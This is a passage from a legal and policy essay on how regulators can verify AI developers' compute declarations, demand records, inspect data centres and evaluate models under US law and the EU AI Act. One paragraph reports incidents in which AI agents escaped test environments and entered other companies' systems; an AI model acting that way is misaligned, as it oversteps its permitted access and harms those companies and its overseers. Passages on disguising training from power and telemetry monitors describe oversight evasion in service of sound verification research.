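5. Is the decider independent of the political and commercial stakes? The European Commission investigates developers, decides whether they broke the rules and sets the fine. A national regulator may work for a government that buys a developer's models or resents its criticism. Under the three *Mathews* factors, that sort of interest raises the risk of error.

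| Question | Points to review afterwards | Points to enforcement through a court | Points to prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a later ruling undo a mistake? | Yes, with money or a corrected decision | Not fully, but the developer can safely refuse until a court rules | No, and the developer cannot hold the step off |
| Does it enter premises or expose secrets? | No | The developer hands over the material itself and can object first | Officials arrive unannounced or take copies |
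| Does it punish? | Yes, and a court with full jurisdiction can rehear the case | Yes, and the constitution reserves the penalty to a court | Rarely relevant, since a penalty can wait for a full hearing |
| What does waiting cost? | A lot | Little | Little, or a judge can rule within hours |
| Is the decider independent? | Yes | Doubtful, but the developer can make the regulator prove its case | No |

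An order to file a missing compute declaration falls in the "review afterwards" column on almost every row. A contested demand for chip logs fits enforcement through a court, and a surprise search fits prior approval. Suspension is harder to place because the answers conflict. A mistaken suspension does lasting damage, which favours going to a judge first, but people may come to harm during the wait.

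A rough calculation helps. Suppose that a share e of the orders a regulator wants to make are mistaken, and that a judge would catch a share c of those. Let H be the harm from a mistaken order that nobody can repair later, d the harm that a justified order prevents each day, t the number of days the judge takes, and K the cost of the application. Asking the judge first is worthwhile when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × d × t + K

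To use some invented numbers, if 10% of orders are mistaken, the judge catches half of them, and each mistaken order does $30 million of irreparable harm, the left side is $1.5 million. If a justified order prevents $200,000 of harm a day, the judge takes three days and the application costs $100,000, the right side is $640,000, so the regulator should ask the judge first. If a justified order prevents ten times as much harm, the right side becomes $5.5 million and the regulator should act at once. But if the judge can rule in six hours in that case, the right side drops to $550,000 and the regulator should ask first. Nobody will know these quantities precisely, and the formula ignores justified orders that a judge wrongly refuses, but the choice clearly depends a lot on how fast the court is.

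When a mistake and a delay would both do serious harm, a legislature can let the regulator issue an order that takes effect immediately but expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it. The review still comes after the order takes effect, but the developer doesn't have to sue to get it.

The answers can also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process*, an American law review article, argues that courts may need to reweigh the *Mathews* factors when circumstances shift, as when cuts to legal services left welfare recipients with little prospect of a lawyer at their hearings. For AI, the change could instead justify fewer safeguards. If regulators learn to check compute figures reliably, they will make fewer mistakes about compute, and a legislature could drop a requirement for a judge's approval that once made sense.

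### The case for asking a judge first

A judge who must approve an order before it takes effect can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone. Preparing for the judge's review also helps, because officials have to write down their evidence for an outsider to examine and may notice gaps themselves.

The best reply comes from *Mathews*, where the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial-style hearing is not always the most effective way to reach a decision. A developer knows its own chips far better than any judge, so sending it a draft order and reading its answer will often catch more mistakes for less money. This reply is persuasive whenever the regulator can safely warn the developer, but it fails for surprise inspections, where a warning would defeat the purpose.

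Prior approval also protects developers against retaliation. A company that loses its model for criticising the government may win in court a year later, but by then its customers have gone and its competitors have learned to keep quiet. After the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, the Center for American Progress described in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier* (2026) how a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's in which his family had invested. The Center, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, still accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It asks for disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, but not for a judge's approval in advance.

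One weakness of the retaliation argument is that a judge ruling on an application sees evidence of danger but seldom of motive. A model can be dangerous even if the official who wants it suspended has a grudge. A statute could help by requiring the regulator to disclose its other dealings with the company and to show that it has treated similar models alike. Informal pressure is harder to deal with. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because the government had asked it to. No version of prior approval can fix that, because when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to approve.

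A judge's approval can also make an order more legitimate. Suspending a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, schools and businesses in many countries, and they will accept the decision more readily if someone with nothing to gain from it has agreed. But whether society should tolerate a small chance of a catastrophe is a political question, and voters can remove a minister who gets it wrong but usually cannot remove a judge. Legislators can meet much of that objection by writing the level of danger that justifies suspension into the statute, so that the judge only decides whether the evidence reaches it. They can do less about the risk that judges will approve whatever officials request, as critics of secret surveillance courts have long alleged, which would make a bad order look better than it is.

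### The case against

Delay is the most obvious objection to requiring a judge's approval first, and good design answers most of it. Courts in many countries keep a judge on call for urgent applications, and a temporary order can cover the hours until the judge rules. Many steps in a dispute over declarations aren't urgent. But some harms, such as an automated cyberattack, could unfold faster than anyone can draft an application, and the paperwork may discourage a small regulator from bringing cases it ought to bring.

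Judges already hear disputes about patents, medicines and bridge failures, with experts on both sides, which is one answer to a second complaint, that they don't understand AI. A judge who approves a step only has to decide whether the evidence supports it. The regulator may also have less expertise than the complaint assumes. Christoph described the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He also cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

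The value of a judge's prior approval depends heavily on what she has to decide. The disability decisions in *Mathews* were easy to document, and so is a compute total, which can be calculated from chip logs and invoices with a multiplication. A court-appointed engineer could explain the calculation to a judge in an afternoon. A forecast that a model will help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to assess because experts disagree, and better procedures can't resolve their disagreement. The judge will either defer to the regulator, in which case her approval adds little, or make her own guess.

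An application to suspend a model may describe an unpatched security flaw or contain classified intelligence, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Judges can sit in private, seal the file and limit who sees it, as they already do in national security cases. They can also protect the developer's secrets by limiting what inspectors copy. But a developer can't challenge evidence it isn't allowed to see. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party. This reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it, because the advocate usually can't discuss the material with that party afterwards.

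The last objection is that a judge asked for early approval may have little evidence to go on, as happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut et al. v. Doehr* (1991). John DiGiovanni wanted to sue Brian Doehr for assault, and asked a Connecticut judge for a $75,000 claim on Doehr's house to secure any damages he might win. His evidence was a sworn statement of five one-sentence paragraphs. The judge approved the claim two days later, and Doehr learned of it only after the sheriff had carried out the order. The Court held that the procedure violated due process, even though a judge had approved the claim in advance. The judge could not realistically assess a fight from one man's account. Nothing suggested that Doehr was about to sell the house, so there was no urgency. A later hearing would not have made up for the harm in the meantime, such as damaged credit and a house that was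 hard to sell.

In an earlier case, the same court had accepted a Louisiana procedure that was also one-sided. The judge had to see a detailed sworn statement, the dispute was about an unpaid debt that documents could prove, and the debtor could get a hearing immediately afterwards. A law on AI developers could copy these conditions and also require the regulator to disclose evidence that weakens its case.

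Better drafting won't help if the regulator has little evidence because the developer is holding it. Reasonable suspicion can be enough for an inspection, because its purpose is to get that evidence. If a regulator could suspend a model on the same suspicion, the developer would be in much the same position as Doehr, with much more to lose. A legislature can reduce the danger by requiring stronger evidence for suspension than for inspection, and by giving the developer a full hearing within days. A different judge should hold the hearing, since the one who approved the order may be reluctant to admit she was wrong.

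## Demanding records and checking a compute declaration

A regulator's first compulsory power over a developer is usually the power to demand records. Officials should know beforehand which records would expose a false compute declaration, because a developer can easily fight a vague demand or answer it without providing anything useful.

### Checking the arithmetic

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, suggests asking developers to calculate compute in two ways, from the chips and from the model's design. A developer that wants to under-report then has to falsify both sets of figures so that they agree.

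The developer in the earlier example declared 8 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, when the true figures were 1.3 × 10^25 and 65%. If it used Nvidia H100s, the run took about 5.6 million chip-hours, which the regulator can confirm from cloud invoices. At full speed, those chips would have done 2 × 10^25 operations in that time. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60% in practice, so the invoices are consistent with any total from 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, and the regulator can't tell from them which side of the EU's threshold the model is on.

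The regulator then asks for the model's size and the amount of training data. Suppose the answer is 200 billion active parameters and 10.8 trillion tokens. Six times their product is about 1.3 × 10^25, or 1.6 times the declared figure. That gap is worth pursuing but isn't proof, because the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when an input is a guess. Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of evidence of non-compliance. A test that only caught gaps that large would miss most developers trying to stay just under a threshold.

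Utilisation is the input to check most closely, because it is easy to guess low. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models far below the EU's threshold, calculates training compute by the Commission's hardware method. The developer measured utilisation while training its smaller model and applied the results, stage by stage, to the larger one. The total came to 4.6 × 10^23 floating-point operations, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given, and one stage ran at 85%. In this case, a developer could have cut its declared compute by more than half by assuming a plausible-sounding 30%, without altering any logs. The peak speed needs checking too, since it roughly doubles when a chip works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

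In the example, only the chip logs can show whether utilisation was 40% or 65%. Erben and colleagues recommend letting developers submit averages for the whole cluster, because at 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes and individual logs become unwieldy. That is sensible for routine filings, but in a dispute the regulator doubts the average itself, so it should also be able to pick a few days at random and ask for the raw logs.

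### Asking suppliers

Cloud companies already collect much of what a regulator needs, because they bill for it. Their records show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how fast the connections between them were. These figures set an upper limit on the customer's training compute. If that limit is below the threshold, the check can end there. The larger *Thomson* model, for example, could not have used more than 7.1 × 10^23 operations, even if its chips had run at full speed throughout.

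Checking a declaration against a cloud company's records has limits. A developer can split a run between several cloud companies, or own the data centre itself, in which case the supplier's records are the developer's own. Erben and colleagues say that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance. The AI Act's power to demand information about these models also applies only to the companies that provide them, not to those that rent them chips.

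Electricity is a useful cross-check because the AI Act already requires a model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. If each H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 5.6 million chip-hours should use roughly 7 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 12 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the developer left some chips or weeks out of its declaration. But it would be weak evidence of utilisation, since a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power.

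These checks don't work if the developer never declared the run, because the regulator has nothing to compare. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do, and asking chip vendors to disclose big sales. Regulators could also map large clusters from public announcements and satellite images. Another clue is a model that scores far better on standard tests than expected from its declared compute, though a better training method could also explain the result.

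### Measuring the chips directly

All these checks rely on records that the developer or its suppliers produced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that none of the existing regimes it examined had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Researchers are working on two such methods.

One way to check a declaration is to repeat part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre, trusted by both sides, that re-runs a piece of a declared workload to confirm that it happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that even an honest developer's run may not replicate exactly, because the result can depend on the particular chips and their random behaviour. In some experiments, though, the random variation looks small compared with the signs of cheating. Re-running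 can support the claim that a declared run happened, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared run.

Another way to check a compute declaration is to monitor the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier had not seen that kind of disguise before. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training, so a data centre with 1,000 such jobs a week might get 30 false alarms. The method also assumes that the operator cannot tamper with the readings.

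A power meter outside the operator's control avoids that assumption. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power draw pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that pulse in five-minute stretches of data and caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the best disguise they found, 13% of runs went undetected for a whole day. In a small-scale test, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%. All the power traces were simulated, so the method still needs a test in a real data centre.

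*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses real data, but from only one chip. Kimpson recorded the current the chip drew while doing permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing forbidden training. The weak point was the recording of permitted work. When he mixed 18 windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm that would have revealed the fault. An inspector who lets the developer make that recording alone could end up with a monitor that never goes off.

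These percentages measure how well the methods detect that training happened, and none of the three studies estimates how many operations it took. Sensors could help confirm the running time in a declaration, or catch a run that nobody declared. The regulator still needs the developer's records to check the total number of operations.

### Article 91 and the Commission's first requests

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for the reply's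 contents. Under *Article 101*, ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as for breaking the Act's other rules for these models. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1%, which doesn't match that text.

A court can annul a request for information that states its purpose too vaguely. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a questionnaire that the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement under competition law. The questions were extremely numerous, and the Commission had described the suspected infringement only vaguely, although it had been investigating for more than two years. A request about compute should avoid this problem fairly easily if it names the model, the figure in doubt and the duty that the developer may have breached.

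The Commission used the power within a month of getting it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August 2026 and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission did not name the recipients or say where they were based.

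A second round followed on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office was analysing the replies to the earlier safety questions. It had now sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This limits any demand for records, since a company cannot hand over records that nobody made.

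Published accounts of these requests do not mention compute, and no fine for a refused or misleading answer has become public.

### Subpoenas in the United States

American agencies demand records mainly through the administrative subpoena and the civil investigative demand. A civil investigative demand can also require written answers to questions. An agency can issue either one before it has accused anyone of wrongdoing.

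The standard comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later told them to file new reports showing that they were obeying. Two companies refused. The Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need to suspect a breach. Justice Robert Jackson compared its power to that of a grand jury, which may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. By that standard, a regulator with statutory authority could ask every developer near 10^26 operations for its chip-hours.

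The test for a records demand is easy to pass, but a judge has to apply it before anyone can force the developer to answer. The judge can enforce the demand, narrow it or reject it. California's Attorney General, for example, can subpoena a developer under the state's general investigation law, but must go to a superior court if the developer won't comply.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits a legislature's ability to shorten this process by fining the refusal itself. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. Five of the nine justices struck down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral reviewer consider the demand before they faced punishment, but they left the duty to keep the records in place. An administrative law judge could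 serve as the reviewer, and officers who suspect tampering can guard the records in the meantime.

A state can therefore require AI developers to keep chip logs for, say, five years. It can probably also fine them for withholding the logs, as long as the fine starts only after a neutral reviewer has rejected their objections or the time for objecting has run out. Courts would probably strike down an on-the-spot penalty for refusing an inspector, unless they put AI development among the few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, that get less protection from inspections.

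### What a developer may withhold

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Commission had ordered a French chemical company to answer a list of questions while investigating a plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove its guilt, but need not give answers that amount to admitting the infringement. The EU's lower court applied the same rule in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* (2001).

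The distinction affects how a regulator should phrase its questions. "How many chips did the run use, and for how long?" is a request for facts, while "Why did you conceal that the run crossed the threshold?" is a request for a confession. Even "Did the run cross the threshold?" is close to one when the suspected breach is a failure to notify. The regulator can avoid the problem by asking for the inputs and calculating the total compute itself.

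Individuals have more protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), about an Italian insider-dealing investigation, the Court of Justice accepted that a person may refuse answers that could establish their own liability for an offence with criminal penalties, but said this doesn't excuse delaying or refusing to attend a hearing. Since the AI Act's fines for these models fall on companies, an engineer could seldom rely on this right unless she personally faced penalties under another law. In the United States, a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. Its employees have one, but they must still produce the company's records.

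Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers. Suppose a developer's in-house lawyer writes a memo on whether discarded synthetic data counts towards the compute total. Under *Upjohn* (1981), the company can normally withhold the memo from an American agency. The European Commission could probably demand it, because the Court of Justice refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case. The chip logs behind the memo are not privileged in either the US or the EU. If the company and the Commission disagree about whether a document is privileged, the Commission's practice in competition cases is to keep it in a sealed envelope until the court has ruled.

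Trade secrets seldom justify withholding records, though they do call for careful handling. The AI Act obliges officials to keep trade secrets confidential, and the regulator can also reduce what it needs to see. Erben and colleagues note that developers usually regard utilisation rates as less sensitive than a model's architecture or the size of its training data. It therefore makes sense to ask for the hardware figures first, and for the rest only if those figures look wrong.

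Officials who don't know what records exist may demand too much. The usual answer is to narrow the demand, but a secure data room can help when they need to search widely. In 2020, in a dispute between Facebook and the European Commission, the president of the EU's General Court ordered that sensitive personal documents go into a virtual data room, where officials could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present before any went into the case file.

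### Answers that don't help

A developer can answer a demand without telling the regulator much, for example by sending four million pages of logs with no index in the hope that a small team will give up. The regulator can prevent this by specifying the format, such as one spreadsheet with a row for each training stage and columns for chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation. It should ask for the underlying logs separately, along with a guide to the file names and the name of an engineer who can explain them.

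Delay is harder to deal with, because each request for more time can be reasonable on its own. Delay sometimes becomes refusal. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission has taken the preliminary view, in an investigation under its foreign subsidies rules, that the shopping platform Temu failed to comply with several requests for information. It helps to stage deadlines, with invoices due in a week and logs in a month, and to give the developer a short period to raise all its objections together. An order to preserve records should apply from the first day, even while the developer contests the other demands.

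The best way to deter delay is to ensure that the developer gains nothing from it. When a foreign exporter withholds its records in a dumping case, trade authorities calculate the duty from the facts they have. An AI regulator could similarly assume a high utilisation rate, say 85%, until the developer proves a lower one. In the running example, that would put the model's compute at 1.7 × 10^25 and give the developer a good reason to produce its logs. The AI Act already allows part of this, since the Commission can designate a model that the developer did not declare.

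An answer can be true but misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he left out his own. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have asked a better follow-up question. Similarly, a developer asked about "the training run" could report the compute for the main run alone and leave out months of later fine-tuning. EU law is stricter because it allows fines for misleading and incomplete answers as well as false ones. Even so, the regulator should define its terms in the request, ask whether the developer has left out any computation, and require a named officer to sign the answer and correct it if new facts emerge.

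### Why this step rarely needs a judge first

Judged by the five questions in the previous section, a demand for records is mild. A mistaken one takes up staff time and exposes some confidential information, but the regulator can return or destroy what it shouldn't have received. Nobody enters the premises, and the demand isn't a punishment. Waiting does little harm as long as the developer has to preserve its records. The regulator's independence matters less than it would for a fine, although repeated demands can be used to harass a company that has criticised the government.

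Most systems accept that risk and let the regulator make the demand alone. They differ only over what happens when a developer refuses. In the EU, the Commission can fine the developer, which then has to go to court to challenge the fine. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has a similar power over online services, and in 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court, which shows that a fine may achieve little against a company with no presence in Britain. In the US, the regulator has to ask a court to enforce its demand, which is slower, but a developer that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt.

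The case for a judge is stronger when the regulator asks a cloud company for a developer's records without telling the developer. The cloud company may have no reason to object, and the developer can't object to a demand it doesn't know about. This weakens the usual argument for letting the regulator act alone, which is that the recipient can object first. American law permits these secret demands. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the target of an investigation has no general right to be told about subpoenas to others. A fairer rule would require the regulator to notify the developer by default and to get a judge's approval to keep a demand secret.

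## Entering premises and examining models

Written answers and chip logs come from the developer, who chooses what to hand over. A regulator that no longer trusts the developer's choices has to send inspectors to the data centre or have evaluators examine the model itself. Judges have controlled official searches for centuries. American colonists resented British customs officers who could search anywhere for smuggled goods, and the US Constitution restricts searches largely for that reason. The power to demand access to a model is much newer, and in the EU no judge approves its use in advance.

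### What inspectors would look for

Several proposals for governing AI rely on site visits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests routine inspections of developers' and cloud companies' facilities, and "challenge" inspections in response to a suspicion. *Certified Safe* (2024) suggests random or routine audits of large data centres to find undeclared training runs.

In the running example, inspectors at the data centre could count the chips, match serial numbers to invoices and read the electricity meter. These checks would be of limited use, because a cluster that holds 10,000 chips today may have held 6,000 during the run, and the false figure in this case was the utilisation rate. The useful evidence is the original logs and the engineers' messages about them, which a surprise visit can secure before anybody edits them. If the regulator only wants to count chips, it can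 give notice, since a company can't easily hide a building full of servers.

### Warrants in the United States

On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to inspect the areas where employees worked. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether somebody had complained. Nobody had, and the agency had picked his business through its selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and, because the inspector had none, turned him away. He refused again after a district court ordered him to let the inspector in.

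In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the business owner by five votes to three. It held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes, and that an inspector needs a warrant or something equivalent if the owner objects. The Court rejected the government's argument that an employer gives up privacy by letting employees in. Employees may report what they see, it said, but an inspector without a warrant has no more right to enter than a member of the public.

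A safety inspection warrant is fairly easy to get. Police investigating a crime must show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of it. A safety inspector can show either evidence of a violation or just that the agency chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often inspectors should visit. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a 1983 application to inspect a steel plant in Alabama. The application consisted of a sworn statement on how the agency had selected the plant, with the inspection plan attached. The company tried to have the warrant quashed, but the court upheld it, finding that the agency had chosen the plant at random under neutral criteria.

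Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a warrant issued on such a low standard would add little protection. The majority thought the warrant was still useful because an outsider confirms that the law permits the inspection, inspectors can't choose targets on a whim, and the owner learns how far the search may go. The majority also doubted that surprise would suffer, because an inspector who is turned away can get a warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced.

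Most owners consent, so the arrangement works much like a subpoena, with a judge involved only after a refusal. It would suit AI developers well because there are so few of them that a regulator could plan to visit every one once a year, which leaves hardly any room for favouritism. The regulator could justify an extra visit with specific evidence, such as the gap in the running example between the declared total and the total calculated from the model's size.

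### Whether AI development is "closely regulated"

American inspectors can search premises without a warrant in a few industries that the courts call closely regulated. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers went to Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles, which state law required. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from the cars and parts in the yard, found that some were stolen, and arrested him.

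The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search because an owner who enters a closely regulated trade expects less privacy. It set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

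The case for adding AI developers to the list of closely regulated industries rests on the danger of their work and on a remark in *Burger* about the age of an industry. New York had regulated vehicle dismantlers for less than a decade when the police searched Burger's yard, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not expect a young industry to have a long history of regulation. In *Patel*, the 2015 case about guest records, the Court refused to add hotels to the list and said that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to the public. Legislators who pass laws on catastrophic risk plainly think that AI development might pose such a risk.

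I don't think that is enough at present. The Court identified only four closely regulated industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards), and it treated the junkyard as a new branch of the second-hand trade, which New York had supervised for well over a century. AI development did not grow out of a trade with a similar history of supervision, and US states do not license it. The law firm Akerman pointed out in 2026 that California and New York had no clear mechanism for checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. It would be odd to call an industry closely regulated when the regulator has so few ways to inspect it. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 bring the industry nearer to close regulation, but the developer hires the auditors.

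A legislature could strengthen the case for warrantless inspections by licensing developers and setting an inspection schedule. In *Patel*, the Court contrasted the Los Angeles hotel rule, which let officers choose whom to check and how often, with a mining law that requires at least four inspections a year. Danger alone would not excuse vague rules. A court stopped New York's cannabis inspections because the rules barely limited the officers' discretion, according to *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* by Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against regulators.

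The boundary is also unsettled in the lower courts. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that requires kennel owners to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the kennel was closely regulated. Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief against continuous GPS tracking of lobster boats, argues that even owners in closely regulated industries should get the chance to object before they comply. A court that accepted this argument might well apply it to sensors that monitor a developer's chips around the clock.

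New York's highest court rejected the warrant exception for closely regulated industries under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so the office that enforces the RAISE Act should plan on needing consent or a warrant. Elsewhere, it makes sense to write a warrant procedure into the statute. Getting a warrant takes a few hours when a developer refuses entry, and the procedure avoids years of litigation over whether AI is a closely regulated industry like mining.

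### Inspections in Europe

The EU's model for surprise inspections is Regulation 1/2003, on the enforcement of competition law. Article 20 lets the Commission order an inspection of business premises by its own decision. Its officials can enter, examine records in any form, take copies, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. The decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the fines for resisting, and the right to challenge it before the EU's courts.

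If a company resists an inspection, Commission officials rely on the national police to force entry. The police must help, but in some countries a judge has to authorise it. The judge checks that the Commission's inspection decision is authentic and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the Commission why it suspects the company, but may not demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

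Homes have more protection. Under Article 21, the Commission can search the home of a director or employee only if it reasonably suspects that business records there may help prove a serious infringement, and only after a national judge has authorised the search.

In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the German railway company argued that searches of its offices should also need a judge's prior approval. Commission officials had searched them in March 2011 over the electricity prices it charged for running trains. The Commission had told its officials beforehand about a separate complaint, concerning a subsidiary that ran container terminals. During the search they came across documents on that subject, and the Commission ordered a second inspection before the first had ended, and later a third.

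The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need a judge's authorisation, because the EU's courts could review the inspection afterwards on both the facts and the law. But it annulled the second and third inspection decisions because the Commission had briefed the officials on an unrelated complaint, in effect sending them to look for something the first decision did not mention. A judge who approved the first search might easily have missed this, since she would have seen only the stated purpose.

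However, the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in *Delta Pekárny v. the Czech Republic* (2014) implies that a government can go without prior approval only if a court can effectively review the inspection afterwards. Czech competition officials had inspected a bakery company in 2003 without a judge's approval, and the authority fined the company for withholding some of its correspondence. Czech courts examined the fine, but none examined whether the inspection had been necessary or how far it had gone. By four votes to three, the European Court found a breach of the right to respect for home and correspondence.

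The latest ruling concerns staff emails that Portugal's competition authority seized from companies it suspected of colluding over radiology services and Covid-19 tests, or of abusing a dominant position in payment processing. A public prosecutor had authorised the seizures, but the companies argued that only an investigating judge could do so.

On 16 July 2026, in *Imagens Médicas Integradas*, the Court of Justice held that business emails are protected communications, but that a competition authority may seize them on business premises without a court's prior authorisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026) explains that national law must strictly limit this power and provide full judicial review afterwards. The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) adds that the review must offer suitable redress and allow a court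 to assess whether the evidence is admissible.

The Court made an exception for phones and computers used for both work and private life, which can reveal a great deal about their owners. If access to such a device could seriously intrude on private life, a court or an independent administrative body has to review it first. The law firm Schoenherr has already asked whether Czech competition officials can keep searching such devices without a judge. The exception would immediately affect inspections of AI developers, because an engineer's candid remarks about a compute figure are as likely to be on her phone as on the company's mail server.

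British practice varies by regulator. Workplace safety inspectors can enter at any reasonable time without a warrant, a power the US Supreme Court refused in *Barlow's*. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can inspect an online service's business premises without a warrant, normally with at least seven days' notice, but it needs a warrant to arrive unannounced. Ofcom's rules seem a better model for AI developers, because they require a judge's approval only for visits that give a company no time to object.

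### What Article 92 allows

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a separate power to evaluate the model. The Commission can use it to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission therefore has to try the milder step of requesting information before it asks for access to check compliance. It can skip that step when investigating systemic risks, which makes sense because a danger may have nothing to do with bad records.

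Before requesting access, the Commission may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must give reasons and contain much the same details as a demand for records. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, requires in Article 2 that the access decision specify the technical means, components and conditions. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have.

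| Access | What evaluators can do with it | What misuse or a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| An application programming interface (API), the channel paying customers use | Send questions and read the answers | Little apart from the test questions |
| Internal access | Test versions that customers never see, including ones without safety filters | Unreleased models and their dangerous abilities |
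| Source code | Read how the training and the safeguards work | Training methods and weak points in the safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version customers really get, and what surrounds it | Customers' conversations and ways into the developer's network |
| Weights | Retrain the model, or study its internal workings directly | The model itself, permanently |

Evaluators have good reasons to want more than an API. If a developer claims that its model won't help anyone make a pathogen, an evaluator with an API can confirm that the model refuses, but the refusal may come from a filter outside the model or from shallow training that someone who stole the weights could undo. With the weights, she can retrain the model for a few days and see whether the refusals disappear. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes this argument for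 outside audits generally and proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access.

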